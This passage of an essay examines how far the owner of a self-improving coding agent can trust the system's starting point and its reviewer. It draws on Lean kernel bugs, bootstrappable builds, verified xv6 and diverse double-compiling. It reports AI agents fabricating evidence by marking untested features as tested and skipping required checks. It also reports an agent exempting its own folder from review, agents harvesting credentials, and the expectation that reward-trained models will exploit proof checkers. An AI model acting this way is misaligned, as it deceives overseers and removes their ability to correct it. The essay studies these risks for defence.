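However, a weak system can cause harm later, through what it built. If it builds a reviewer that skips one folder, the flaw does no harm until a much more capable agent proposes a bad edit to that folder and the edit passes. The experiments on insecure habits showed that early flaws can last through many rounds of improvement.

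Weakness makes an agent less likely to carry out a clever sabotage but more likely to make an ordinary mistake, which is enough to disable a reviewer. An agent also needs little ability to leave a misleading record. Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence during the construction of Nidus. One agent marked features as tested when it had never tested them. Another kept skipping the checks required before a chip-design run, at a cost of $100 to $150 for each run that then failed.

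Defenders reasonably reply that early mistakes are easy to fix, because people can throw the system away and start again while it is weak and small. But this holds only if somebody looks for the mistakes while they are still easy to fix. The argument therefore supports a short delay before checking change 1, and it gets weaker with every change that depends on the reviewer.

### Where the scrutiny goes

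An exemption also puts the least scrutiny on the part with the most influence over later changes. Suppose the agent will propose 300 edits, 30 of them bad. A working reviewer that catches 90 percent of the bad edits lets 3 through, while a flawed reviewer that approves everything lets through all 30.

Suppose the owner has one afternoon to read code and catches 60 percent of the flaws in whatever she reads. If change 1 has a 10 percent chance of containing that flaw, reading it prevents about 1.6 bad edits on average (0.1 × 0.6 × 27). Reading an ordinary edit that a working reviewer has already approved prevents fewer than 0.01. Real numbers will differ, but they would have to differ enormously for the ordinary edit to be the better use of her time.

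It is especially bad to exempt acceptance rules that the system can edit, because a higher score may then only mean an easier standard. According to *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026), no amount of validation inside an improvement loop can distinguish an easier standard from real progress, so the paper measures trust by what the loop cannot write to. An agent cannot make an unchecked benchmark easier if it has no way to edit it, though the benchmark may still be wrong.

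He and Yu (2026), in *Verifiable Agentic Infrastructure*, provide a documented case of careful checks on top of an unchecked base. Their framework governs changes to cloud systems, not an agent's changes to itself, but it makes the same kind of assumption. Suppose an agent wants to shut down a server:

1. One component assembles a record of the request, the server's current state, the relevant policies, the risk and the limits on what the agent may do.
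2. Several evaluators read the record and vote. A high-risk request needs four approvals from at least three kinds of evaluator.
3. If the vote passes, another component issues a temporary credential for that one action on that one server, typically valid for five minutes.
4. A permanent log stores the whole history.

In a test with 10,000 synthetic requests, the framework blocked or escalated all 2,400 unsafe ones. A simpler system that only checked policies in advance let 336 of them through.

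He and Yu treat the agent as untrusted, but assume that nobody has compromised the components in these four steps or the underlying system meant to intercept every action. They disclose this exemption plainly and repeatedly. But they offer no independent evidence that the assumption holds, and they set no date for reviewing it, so the exemption stands indefinitely.

He and Yu's test does cover some faults inside the verification layer. They fed in 200 malformed evaluator outputs, and the voting rule rejected or escalated every one, whereas a single evaluator would have let 61 through. The test provides less evidence about the component that assembles the record. All the evaluators read the same record, so if it doesn't show that another service depends on the server, they may all approve the shutdown. He and Yu acknowledge that stale or incomplete information can mislead the vote, and that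 evaluators with a common blind spot provide less protection than their number suggests.

### Forty-nine removals from Nidus

Nidus comes closer to the owner's situation because it governed its own construction. Its central file contains the requirements, the design and a set of "proof obligations", which are rules the file must satisfy. For example, every requirement must link to a component that fulfils it. When an agent proposes a change, a program called the kernel checks the result against the rules and saves it only if it passes. The rules are in the same file, so changes to them must pass too.

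Gorinevski tested this by trying to remove 49 elements from a sandbox copy and recording which removals the system rejected:

| Element removed | Attempts | Rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Link from a requirement to the design | 11 | 11 |
| Component | 6 | 6 |
| Design element | 6 | 6 |
| Requirement | 11 | 9 |
| Connector between components | 5 | 0 |
| Proof obligation | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 49 | 32 |

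The system protected most of the design, but it did not protect any of the rules it used to do so. An agent in that sandbox could have deleted the rule about linking requirements and then added a requirement with no link, and both changes would have passed.

Gorinevski attributes the ten missed removals to the sandbox, which lacked an "immutable" flag that the production version uses to protect its rules. In a separate test that supports this, he added a rule with the flag. The system accepted the rule, then rejected both a requirement that broke it and an attempt to remove it.

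The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The paper also describes a safeguard that prevents the number of proof obligations from falling, which should have blocked all ten removals with or without the flag. Perhaps the sandbox lacked this safeguard too, but the explanation covers only the flag. One successful test of one flagged rule is also weak evidence about the 238 obligations in production. Gorinevski, who has applied for a patent on the mechanism, ran every deployment inside one organisation and lists independent replication as future work.

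Even a flag that works perfectly will protect a mistaken rule if someone flags it at the start. The paper's main theorem has the same limit. It shows that if the starting file satisfies the starting rules and the kernel accepts each later change, then every later version satisfies the rules in force at the time. It does not establish that the starting file satisfies those rules or that the rules are any good. Gorinevski also assumes that the kernel is uncompromised, the test runners are honest and whoever writes the shared rules is trustworthy.

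The removal study is a good argument against exempting the base. In only 49 attempts, it showed that nothing stopped an agent from deleting a connector. No existing rule covered this, so someone had to try deleting things to find the gap. Gorinevski then had a new rule added through the system's normal process.

### When a temporary exemption makes sense

A temporary exemption is easiest to defend when the evidence isn't available yet and waiting would cause problems. For example, the only person who can audit the reviewer might be away until Friday. The owner could still switch the reviewer on today if she writes down that nobody has checked change 1, what could go wrong if it is faulty, and who will examine it with which tools.

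The deadline for the audit should depend on the number of changes as well as the date. If one change in ten is bad, a reviewer that approves everything will let in about two bad changes in the first twenty, and the owner can reread all twenty in an afternoon. After 300 changes, she would have about thirty bad ones to find, and other work would depend on them. Until the audit, she should keep a copy of the system from before change 1, give the agent no access to anything she can't restore, and postpone change 7, in which a possibly faulty reviewer would choose its own replacement.

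She also needs something to enforce the deadline. A launcher that the agent can't edit could stop accepting changes after the twentieth unless the auditor has signed off. Similarly, He and Yu let an agent act under different voting rules in an emergency, but they still require a record, a narrow credential (typically valid for two minutes) and a review afterwards.

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes an even shorter window. Its system keeps a list of the people or organisations whose signatures it will accept on new agent skills. The list can be changed only during startup, before the system has read any outside input, and is then locked permanently. This gives outsiders very little chance to influence the list, but the lock would also preserve a name the owner had entered by mistake, so someone should read the list before it is locked.

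An exemption is much harder to defend when an outside check is already available. Comparing two lists of files takes a few minutes, so the owner has no reason to put it off until Friday.

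## Making the trusted starting point small and its remaining risk low

After the owner has compared the two lists and read change 1, there could still be a serious flaw. She could accept that she has to trust something and try to make it as safe as possible. Builders who take this approach keep the trusted base short and simple enough for a person to check all of it. They put it where the agent can't edit it, so that their check stays valid, and keep earlier versions so they can undo a bad change.

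Suppose code contains one serious mistake per 10,000 lines on average, scattered at random. A 200-line program has about a 2 percent chance of containing at least one, while a 20,000-line program has about an 86 percent chance. Real mistakes tend to cluster in difficult code, so cutting easy code helps less than these figures suggest.

Keeping old versions reduces the damage a flaw can do but doesn't make a flaw less likely, and it works only for things the owner controls. Kang and Kim recount that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they harvested credentials from its servers. Restoring an earlier version of the agents would not have made those credentials secret again.

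### How the risks add up

Suppose the seed has a 2 percent chance of being flawed, and the agent then makes 50 changes. As long as everything so far is sound, each change has a 0.1 percent chance of being bad and getting past the gate. The chance that all is well at the end is

0.98 × 0.999^50 ≈ 0.93

Perfect gates would raise this to 0.98 and no further, because they do nothing about the seed.

| Chance of a flawed seed | Chance of a bad acceptance at each change | Chance that all is well after 50 changes |
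| --- | --- | --- |
| 2% | 0.1% | 93.2% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 94.2% |
| 2% | 0.05% | 95.6% |
| 2% | 0.01% | 97.5% |
| 2% | 0% | 98.0% |
| 0.2% | 0.01% | 99.3% |

With the original numbers, the 50 changes together carry more risk than the seed, so halving the gate's error rate helps more than halving the seed's. Once the gate lets through only one bad change in 10,000, most of the remaining risk is in the seed.

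But the table counts a single bad edit and a disabled reviewer as equally bad, so it understates how much the owner gains by reading change 1.

The calculation assumes that later work does not repair the seed. If the agent had an even chance of finding a flaw in the seed and undoing everything it let in, the seed would contribute only 1 percent, and the total would rise to 94.2 percent. An even chance seems too hopeful for a reviewer that skips its own folder, since the agent gains nothing by fixing it.

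The 2 percent is the hardest number to justify. To show with 95 percent confidence, from a track record alone, that a way of building seeds fails less than 2 percent of the time, someone would need to build about 150 seeds in a row without a failure and confirm separately that each one was sound. Nobody building coding agents has a record like that, so the owner has to estimate the risk from what she knows about the seed, which is easier when the seed is small.

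### From a few hundred bytes to a compiler

Thompson's back door could survive because each compiler binary came from an earlier one. Anyone who builds a Linux system from source depends on earlier binaries in the same way. The blog post *Finding the Bottom Turtle* points out that building gcc, a widely used C compiler, already requires a C compiler and most of a basic Unix system. Most distributions solve this by starting with some binaries they can't rebuild.

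Bootstrappable builds replace those binaries with a chain that starts from a few hundred bytes of machine code:

1. The starting program, from a project called stage0, reads hexadecimal digits and puts the matching bytes into memory. A person can decode it by hand with the processor's manual.
2. A programmer uses it to enter a tiny assembler, which accepts names for instructions and memory locations in place of raw numbers.
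3. The assembler builds either a basic C compiler or an interpreter for Scheme, a small programming language.
4. Either of these can start GNU Mes, which combines a C compiler written in Scheme with a Scheme interpreter written in simple C.
5. Mes builds tcc, a C compiler of a few hundred kilobytes.
6. tcc builds gcc 2.95, which builds gcc 4.7, which builds the current gcc.

At the time of the post, developers had not yet joined stage0 to Mes, so the chain began with ready-made Mes binaries. Even so, the chain cut the binaries people had to trust from about 250 megabytes to about 60. Later chains begin with the few hundred bytes.

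Reading those bytes doesn't show that the rest is sound. Someone also has to read the later source code, and tcc's alone may run to a megabyte or two. But every later flaw has to appear in source code that people can read. For example, the number 11 that Thompson deleted from his compiler's source would have to appear somewhere in the chain's source code.

The chain also runs on hardware that nobody has checked in the same way. On an ordinary PC, hundreds of megabytes of firmware run before the starting program's first instruction, and some of it can monitor and change whatever runs above it. One reader in LWN's *Comments on "Bootstrappable builds"* (2021) suggests building a refrigerator-sized computer out of relays, which would perform perhaps ten instructions per second. *Finding the Bottom Turtle* proposes a very simple machine without firmware, on which people would build the firmware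 for a better machine, and so on up to software for ordinary PCs. Those PCs would still have untrusted firmware, but the software on them would have a clean origin.

Some programmers think this is excessive. Another LWN reader argues that nobody in 1995 could have planted a back door in gcc that would survive into versions for a type of processor released in 2000. That argument is reasonable against a very old attack but weaker against a recent one. For the owner of a coding agent, the compiler is probably a small part of the 2 percent anyway, and a mistake in her own review code is far more likely.

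### A short program that judges a long proof

A person can't read every proof that an AI system produces, but a short program can check them. In Lean, a person or a model writes a proof in a convenient language, with commands that search for missing steps. A large front end turns this into a full record in which each step follows one of a small set of rules. The kernel, a much shorter program, then checks the record in the same way regardless of who found the proof or how.

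Kang and Kim describe this as a statistical proposer working with a deductive verifier. A better proposer finds more proofs in the time available, but it doesn't make the accepted proofs more correct, because the verifier already checks each one for correctness. They also prove that if no algorithm can decide which statements have proofs, any such pair with a limited number of tries fails to prove infinitely many provable statements. So the owner can rely on an accepted proof, but she can conclude little from a failure to find one.

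Hickey (2026), in *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, reports what one person built with this arrangement in five weeks. He directed a small group of AI agents that wrote a verified compiler, the software to run on top of it and a processor design, which he sent for manufacture. He read none of the proofs, and they covered only part of the chip. In the first design he submitted, 288 of the 902 one-bit memory cells came from designs that Lean's kernel had checked, and the agents wrote the hardware code for the rest.

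Hickey also reports that his log of caught errors runs to number 256 and that no incorrect proof got into the record. But the kernel determines which proofs count as incorrect, so finding none in the record doesn't rule out a fault in the kernel. Lean's developers were fixing several such faults that same summer.

Even a correct kernel can accept a bad proof. Lean has a placeholder, "sorry", for unproved steps, and the kernel accepts it as an axiom. In Koomullil (2026), *Formally Verified Patent Analysis via Dependent Type Theory*, a proof therefore counts only if it passes the kernel and a separate audit finds no axioms beyond the three standard ones. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) warns about the Lean command native_decide, which runs compiled code and accepts the result without checking it. Allowing it means trusting the entire compiler, where known bugs have led to proofs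 of false statements.

Even the message on the screen can be wrong. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a few nonsensical lines with the blue check marks that Lean displays for a correct proof. The security company found the fault while using GPT-5.6 to try out a new code-review tool. The fault was in a function that cuts up text, outside the kernel, and affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

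Lean's developers recommend a program called comparator for proofs that might be deliberately misleading. It checks them against a conservative list of axioms and disallows risky commands such as native_decide.

### The faults in Lean's kernel

The kernel had faults too. Lean's release notes from 22 July to 14 September 2026 list eight that could let the kernel accept a false statement, and one possible case. People found at least five of them with the help of AI.

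Patrick Hulin found a flaw in Lean with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), a malicious program could use it to make the kernel accept a proof of any statement, but only if the program ran in the same process as the kernel. Such a program could already cheat in cruder ways, and the flaw did not affect comparator.

A more serious fault came to light a few days later, on 25 July, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean accepted it because the kernel failed to check certain parts of nested data types. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that the exploit worked even with comparator. The developers pushed a fix one hour after receiving a short version of the exploit, according to the official postmortem that skybrian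 quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*.

The developers then searched the kernel for related problems. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes, including the fixes for these two faults. Three more fix soundness faults, one of which could also get past comparator. Most of the rest make the kernel check things it had previously assumed.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI reported the remaining three faults, which he found using the company's internal models. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains each one:

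- The kernel often has to test whether two expressions are equal. It saved time by combining earlier answers, so if A matched B and B matched C, it would report that A matched C even where its own test would have failed to establish this. The answer could then depend on which questions had come before, and a crafted proof could turn this into a contradiction. The new version stores each answer separately.
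- Lean restricts what a proof may extract from a proposition. When the kernel couldn't work out whether something was a proposition, it answered "no" and the restriction didn't apply. It now rejects such cases. The developers had to make the same repair in a second file that contained a copy of the old check.
- Lean's runtime, the software that supports running programs, counts how many times each object is in use. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, a proof could push this count past its maximum so that it started again from zero. Lean could then discard something still in use, and an attacker could exploit the damage. The count now freezes at its limit.

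The counting fault has nothing to do with logic, and it shows that the trusted base always included more than the kernel. The same release also will not build with older versions of GMP, a library for arithmetic on large numbers, because bugs in those versions could make Lean accept false results in rare cases.

DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, take these faults as evidence that proof checkers only hide the need for trust. They are right that the kernel is ordinary software and that one false theorem in a shared library would let people derive anything from it. But with a working checker, mathematicians can accept a proof without trusting the model's reasoning, though the paper claims otherwise.

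A small kernel is still easier to repair. Its developers could find the cause of a bug and fix it within an hour, which nobody can do with a language model's weights. They can then recheck every stored proof with the repaired kernel. An owner who discovers a mistake in her language-model reviewer can also have old edits reviewed again, but the new reviews will still be opinions rather than proof checks.

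The repairs conflict with keeping the trusted base fixed. Each new version of the kernel is a new gate, and its added checks mean more code. The owner has to let people update a checker that the agent can't change, and she then depends on those updates being sound.

How much the faults matter depends on where the proofs come from. Lean's developers say the last three require deliberately constructed input, so they hardly affect a mathematician checking her own work. They could matter more with a self-improving agent that is rewarded for accepted proofs. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, Max bets that models trained this way will learn to exploit Lean, because reinforcement learning keeps producing models that cheat. The Atari and certificate experiments make that plausible, although they didn't involve proof checkers.

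### What a second checker adds

A second kernel, written by other people, can catch a false proof that the official one accepts. Nanoda and Lean4Lean are two such checkers. Lean4Lean reimplements the kernel in Lean itself, and the project also aims to prove that the checker follows Lean's logic correctly.

Two checkers that failed independently would rarely accept the same false proof. In 2026, Nanoda caught both exploits based on the kernel's stored answers, but like the kernel, it accepted the false proof that relied on the "not a proposition" mistake. Lean's developers believe that Lean4Lean doesn't have that mistake.

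Nanoda didn't have the fault behind the Collatz proof either, but Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit this fault in the official kernel and an unrelated one in nanoda. DeMillo and Lipton blame nanoda's failure here on blind spots that the checkers shared, which contradicts Lean's own account. Shared blind spots were the problem with the later mistake about propositions.

A second checker helps a great deal against honest errors. An agent that searches for weaknesses would have to find one in each checker, which is harder but clearly possible.

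What the checkers run on also matters. Any kernel that used Lean's runtime was potentially exposed to the counting fault. Lean4Lean normally uses that runtime because it is a Lean program, but Nanoda doesn't.

### A gate with 72 possible inputs

If a gate's decision depends on only a few facts, a program can try every combination. Soni (2026), in *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems*, does this for an open-source system called Antahkarana. An "improver" proposes changes to the system, and a fixed gate has to satisfy five rules, which Soni calls invariants:

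- It adopts a change only if the change brings a verified gain and has passed a test with simulated attacks. A tie isn't enough.
- The improver can't edit the gate's criteria.
- The system can undo any adopted change in one step.
- The gate adopts nothing if its only tests are out of date, so the improver can't keep fitting its changes to the same ones.
- Gains have to show up in externally verified answers. The model's own confidence doesn't count.

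Soni's model of the gate has only 72 possible inputs, and the checker confirmed all five rules for every one. Three yes-or-no facts and two facts with three possible values each would give the same number of combinations.

A checker that always reported success would have produced the same result, so Soni also made five faulty versions of the gate, each breaking one rule. The checker caught all five and gave the shortest example of each failure. The owner could run a similar test by adding a folder to her reviewer's skip list and confirming that her script detects the change.

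Soni then ran the gate with a small language model on real hardware. The model proposed a new strategy for answering questions, the gate adopted it, and accuracy on questions held back for testing rose from 20 to 70 percent. The gate rejected a change that only made the model more confident and another that made it less accurate. The gate adopted nothing on tasks that a capable model could already do. The safety checks and routing around the model took 0.021 milliseconds per request, compared with about 270 for the model itself.

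Soni ran this once, with his own tests, and acknowledges that he graded his own results. The exhaustive check is stronger evidence, but it covers only the decision the gate makes from facts that other parts of the system have to establish. If the simulated attacks miss a weakness, or the test answers are wrong, the gate will adopt a bad change while following all five rules. The 72 cases also describe a simplified model of the gate, which the actual code may not match.

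An earlier part of the same system would help the owner more directly, because its improver can only propose changes to policy rules, such as a threshold or a list of blocked actions. The proposal format cannot refer to the code that judges proposals. A separate mechanism checks whether a proposal makes the policy stricter or looser. Stricter proposals can take effect automatically after passing the tests, while looser ones always need a person's approval. With a similar arrangement, the agent could not have added its own folder to the reviewer's skip list without asking her.

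### A verified operating system and its faulty hardware model

Builders can also prove that the trusted code itself is correct. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) did this for xv6, a small teaching operating system, in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*. The xv6 kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart, has 6,657 lines of code. The proof has about 1.6 million lines, roughly 240 for every line of the kernel. AI agents wrote much of the proof under close direction, and the project took 102 days.

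Kaashoek and Zeldovich worked on the overall plan and the intermediate statements that the agents had to prove. Their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as the paper. They did not have to read the proofs, because the proof checker Rocq verifies them.

The proof covers the exact bytes of the finished program, so nobody has to trust the compiler that produced them. If a compiler like Thompson's had inserted code that made the theorem false, the proof would have failed. A bootstrappable build instead makes the compiler trustworthy by rebuilding it from readable source.

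One of the theorems covers what a user sees on the console. If she types "echo hello world", the system can print only "hello world" or one of a few listed errors. The theorem holds for every possible timing of the processor cores and for power cuts at any moment. A system that printed nothing would also satisfy it, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that people can easily run xv6 and see that it responds. The proof also doesn't rule out one program learning another's secrets.

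The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6, a teaching operating system of fewer than 7,000 lines. Some of the bugs could crash it, so even a short, readable program can contain serious mistakes.

It also uncovered a bug in the formal description of the RISC-V processor and another in the tool that translates such descriptions into Lean. The processor description comes from RISC-V International, which maintains the standard, and is part of the proof's trusted base, along with Rocq and a model of the memory and devices. If the description is wrong, the proof applies to a processor that differs from the real one.

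Building on a trusted part is therefore one way to test it, but this catches some mistakes more reliably than others. A mistake in the processor description that makes a true theorem impossible to prove will hold up the work until someone finds it, while one that makes the theorem easier to prove may go unnoticed.

### The part of the seed that stays large

The main objection to this approach is that an AI system's seed includes a trained model, which nobody can make small. One of the models in the certificate experiments, Qwen3.5-397B, has 397 billion weights. A person reading one weight per second would need about 12,600 years to finish and still wouldn't know how the model behaves.

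Shrinking the code doesn't remove the risk that comes from the model. Suppose the seed's 2 percent risk consists of 0.5 percent from the code and acceptance rules and 1.5 percent from the model. Perfect code and rules would still leave the 1.5 percent, because the model inside the reviewer could approve bad edits.

A common reply is that people don't need to trust the model if it only makes proposals and a small checker decides whether to accept them. The xv6 theorem includes an example. A user can run an unverified program in a sandbox, and the program can then print anything on the console until the next restart. The kernel stays sound whatever the program does, and the system's behaviour is fully predictable again after the restart.

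The owner could arrange her system similarly. A short launcher outside the repository would save a copy before each edit, compare the file lists, run a fixed set of tests and refuse any edit to the tests or to itself. The language model would still write and review the edits, but a bad model could no longer switch off those checks.

A short program can serve as the trusted starting point for properties that someone can state exactly. It can check that an edit stays inside one folder, that a proof is valid, or that the reviewer opened every file. Nobody knows how to write rules for whether an edit is harmless or a summary is fair, so a short program can't check those.

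In Koomullil's system for analysing patents, a language model scores how well each element of a patent claim matches a product, and Lean checks the calculations that use those scores. If the model gives a high score to an element the product doesn't have, the conclusion will be wrong even though the calculations are correct. Koomullil compares this to a calculator, which guarantees the arithmetic but not the figures people enter. Kang and Kim argue more generally that no mathematical check can settle whether a model has learned the true probability of something, because that depends on the world.

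Hickey says only people can decide whether the specification describes what they want and whether the statement the machine proved means what they think it means. He has his agents restate each theorem in simpler terms and prove that the original implies the simpler version. The simpler version may therefore omit part of what the theorem says, but it cannot add anything the theorem doesn't imply.

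People can get a definition wrong even when they have thought hard about it. DeMillo and Lipton recall Euler's formula, under which a solid's corners minus its edges plus its faces always equal 2. The total is 2 for a cube but 0 for a solid shaped like a picture frame. Euler had not thought to exclude shapes with holes, and mathematicians took about a century more to settle the definition. A proof checker would have accepted a valid proof for whatever definition he gave it.

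The owner can add rules as she discovers more ways for edits to go wrong. A rule against switching off certificate checks would fit in a few lines, and it would have caught most of the insecure code that the contaminated agents wrote. But someone has to know about a problem before they can write a rule against it. Each new rule also adds to the code the owner has to trust, so a checker meant to cover every kind of insecure code would no longer be small.

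## Holding the first change to the same evidence standard

A small seed is easier to check, but the owner still has to decide how much evidence to require before she accepts it. She could require as much for change 1 as her gate will require for changes 2 to n.

### The same strength from a different procedure

Change 1 can't go through the same procedure as change 2, because the reviewer doesn't exist yet. An outside check can still give the owner equally strong evidence if it separates good edits from bad ones as well as the reviewer would. Suppose a working reviewer passes every good edit and one bad edit in ten. A good edit is then ten times as likely to pass as a bad one, and this ratio measures how strongly a pass counts as evidence. The outside check would need a ratio of at least ten.

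Insisting on the same procedure could lower the standard of evidence. If the owner runs the finished reviewer on its own source code, and a flaw disables it half the time, a sound version is less than twice as likely to pass as a flawed one.

The owner can estimate the ratio for an outside check by planting mistakes in copies of change 1 and counting how many the check catches. If it catches 29 out of 29, she can be 95 percent confident that it catches at least 90 percent of mistakes like the ones she planted.

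Equally strong evidence doesn't always leave equal risk. If 10 percent of ordinary edits are bad, an edit that passes this kind of check has a 1.1 percent chance of being bad. If change 1 is long and complicated and has a 30 percent chance of a flaw, passing the same check leaves a 4.1 percent chance. The owner would need a second check to get the risk as low as an ordinary edit's.

### The argument for parity

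The case for holding change 1 to the gate's standard runs as follows:

1. The more harm a mistake could do, the stronger the evidence we should require before accepting a change.
2. A flaw in change 1 could do at least as much harm as a flaw in a later change, because it can affect the verdict on every later change.
3. So we should require at least as much evidence for change 1 as for later changes.

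Engineers already apply premise 1. One example in *Grading the Graders* is DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software whose assurance levels depend on what would happen if the software failed. In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, Mohamed Ghanem also considers how severe a mistake would be, but gives the most weight to whether people can undo it. Reversibility matters for change 1, which gets harder to undo with every approval.

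The probability of a mistake matters too. Correcting a spelling error in a comment needs little evidence, even if the comment is in the review code. But change 1 is code that nobody has used before, so the owner can't assume a flaw is unlikely.

Premise 2 is not true of every later change. Suppose change 212 gives the agent access to a customer database, and a bad version would do enormous damage. A faulty reviewer would approve the bad version, but the agent would have to propose it first. If the chance of that is one in ten, the expected damage from a faulty reviewer is a tenth of the damage from a bad change 212. The owner may reasonably want more evidence for change 212 than for change 1.

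But her gate applies one standard to all edits, and disabling a reviewer does more harm than a typical bad edit. So the conclusion holds if "later changes" means typical ones.

The same standard may even be too lenient. In the earlier example with 300 edits, a reviewer that approved everything let in 27 more bad edits than a working one. If the owner wants change 1 to carry no more expected harm than an ordinary approved edit, its chance of being flawed should be 1.1 percent divided by 27, or about 0.04 percent. If outside checks fail independently and each catches 90 percent of flaws, two would reduce a 10 percent chance to about 0.11 percent, and three would reduce it to about 0.01 percent.

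Ghanem also requires a person to decide any change to a specification or to the criteria for accepting work, however much machine evidence supports it. A machine may draft such a change. Software may sometimes merge ordinary code without a person's approval, if tests and an independent reviewer have passed it and people can easily reverse it. But a person must decide changes 1 and 7, because they set the criteria for accepting later work.

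### Whether anyone could meet the standard

The seed includes the model's weights, and the owner probably can't get evidence this strong for them. Nobody knows how to show that a set of tests would catch 90 percent of the serious flaws in a language model.

However, if the reviewer uses the same model, the owner can't show that her gate catches 90 percent of bad edits either. She should then lower her estimate of how many bad edits it catches and limit what the system may do, because exempting change 1 from the standard would only hide the problem.

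Another objection is that no project would start if it needed this much evidence on the first day. But premise 1 also allows a lower standard when a mistake can do little harm. If the agent works in a sandbox, on copies of files and with no outside access, a short check of change 1 may be enough. The owner needs stronger evidence before she connects the agent to anything valuable.

People can also share the work of checking. Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, expects that few people will want to run his test for compilers themselves. He suggests that trusted organisations run it on each release and publish a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that lets others confirm they have the same file. Similarly, thousands of people who use the same coding agent could rely on one careful audit of its starting code, though each would still have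 to check their own change 1.

### Checking a compiler with another compiler

Wheeler's test, diverse double-compiling, can detect a back door like the one in Thompson's compiler. Henry Spencer proposed the idea in a short post in 1998. Wheeler worked out its assumptions, proved that the test works if they hold, and tried it on real compilers.

In the simplest case, the suspect is a compiler binary, A, with published source code, s. Its developers claim that they used a compiler built from s to compile s again, and that the result was A. The tester also needs an independent compiler, T, that can compile s. She then does the following:

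1. She compiles s with A and confirms that the result is identical to A. This shows that the build is repeatable, but Thompson's compiler would also pass.
2. She compiles s with T and calls the result B. The bytes in B will differ from those in A, because T translates code in its own way.
3. She compiles s again, this time with B, and calls the result C.
4. She compares C with A, bit by bit.

If A is honest, A and B are translations of the same source, so they should behave the same way. Wheeler illustrates this with a short program that prints the result of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. Here the program is itself a compiler, and its output is a binary. A compiles s into A, so B should also compile s into A, and so C should be identical to A.

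Suppose instead that A contains a back door that isn't in s. T translates only what s contains, so neither B nor C has the back door, and C doesn't match A. The test also catches Thompson's honest mistake of typing 12 instead of 11 for the vertical tab. T translates \v as 11, so C contains 11 while A still contains 12.

A match shows that the binary does what the source code describes. Someone still has to read the source, because C would also match A if the developers had written a back door openly into s.

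The test depends on these main assumptions:

- T, the computer that runs the test and the tool that compares the files contain nothing that would affect this particular test. T can be slow, and it can even be malicious in other ways.
- T translates s as its developers intended, including any unusual features of the language that they used.
- The compiler that s describes gives the same output whenever it gets the same input. T doesn't have to.

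### What happened when Wheeler tried it

Wheeler started with tcc, the small C compiler also used in bootstrappable builds, and used the much larger GCC as T. The first comparison failed for two reasons unrelated to tampering. A bug in tcc made it write some instructions in a longer form than necessary, and it left two bytes of certain 12-byte constants unset. Wheeler worked around both problems and then got an exact match.

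He then tested two small Lisp compilers, one of which its author had deliberately corrupted. Both could reproduce themselves from the clean source, so step 1 found no problem. The full test produced a match for the uncorrupted compiler but not for the corrupted one. The extra code in the corrupted binary checked for a login program, which made its purpose obvious.

The largest test was on GCC itself, with an Intel compiler as T. Again the files didn't match at first. Contrary to the documentation, GCC's build scripts didn't rebuild everything, but copied one component from an earlier stage. After Wheeler forced a complete rebuild, the files were identical. He had to build the suspect GCC binary himself because the Linux distribution he first tried hadn't recorded enough information for its binary to be recreated.

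These tests show that the method works on a widely used compiler and can catch a planted back door. They don't show how common such back doors are, since Wheeler found no previously unknown ones. The failed comparisons also show how much work the test takes. An owner who tries something similar should expect harmless mismatches and can't count one as a pass until she has explained it.

### Whether the outside check only moves the problem

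Evron (2009) raised the regress objection with Wheeler in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, a mailing-list thread named after the dissertation. He wrote that people could follow the chain of trust forever unless they took something on blind faith. In this case, the compiler T might be corrupt, and so might whatever built it.

Wheeler replied that the tester can widen the meaning of "compiler" to include other components, such as the operating system, and test those too. This reduces what the tester has to trust, but it doesn't end the regress.

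Wheeler's dissertation gives a better answer, which is to use compiler T only to check compiler A. An attacker then has to corrupt both compilers in ways that produce the same result. If the owner switched from A to T instead, she would depend on T as completely as she had depended on A. *David A. Wheeler's Page on Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* adds that the owner can choose T after the attack has taken place. She could even write T herself and keep it secret, so the attacker would have to corrupt a compiler he has never seen.

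Like the script that compares file lists, T can be fallible as long as it is unlikely to fail in the same way as A. Wheeler argues that GCC and Intel's compiler probably met this condition, because separate organisations produced them and Intel would have taken a serious legal risk by copying GCC's code. This is good evidence that the two compilers have different origins, but it doesn't measure how often they fail together. Wheeler accepts that unless someone has proved T trustworthy, a match is "more like a legal" proof than a mathematical one.

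### Why trained models are harder

Monperrus's experiment, in which a coding agent wrote another agent from its own 926-word specification, resembles steps 2 and 3. But a specification that short leaves many details open, so two honest agents will usually write different files. The owner would have to compare how the files behave, because comparing them bit by bit would reveal nothing.

Hatta (2026) points out in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* that model weights depend on the training data, the settings, the random numbers drawn during training, the software versions and the hardware. If a developer publishes only some of these, nobody else can rebuild the model or confirm that the published weights came from the stated process.

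Hatta proposes extending reproducible builds to advanced AI. A build is reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets an identical result, down to the last bit. He sets out seven requirements:

| Requirement | What it asks for |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Inputs | A complete list, including the exact training data |
| 2. Training | The same result every time, or a result within a stated tolerance |
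| 3. Tools | A record of the exact software and hardware, or software that removes the differences between machines |
| 4. Attestation | Outside organisations that repeat the work and publish what they get |
| 5. Logging | A signed record of every change the system makes to itself, which nobody can alter later |
| 6. Recursive verifiability | Self-modifications that people can audit and that keep the system reproducible |
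| 7. Cost | Demands that developers can afford |

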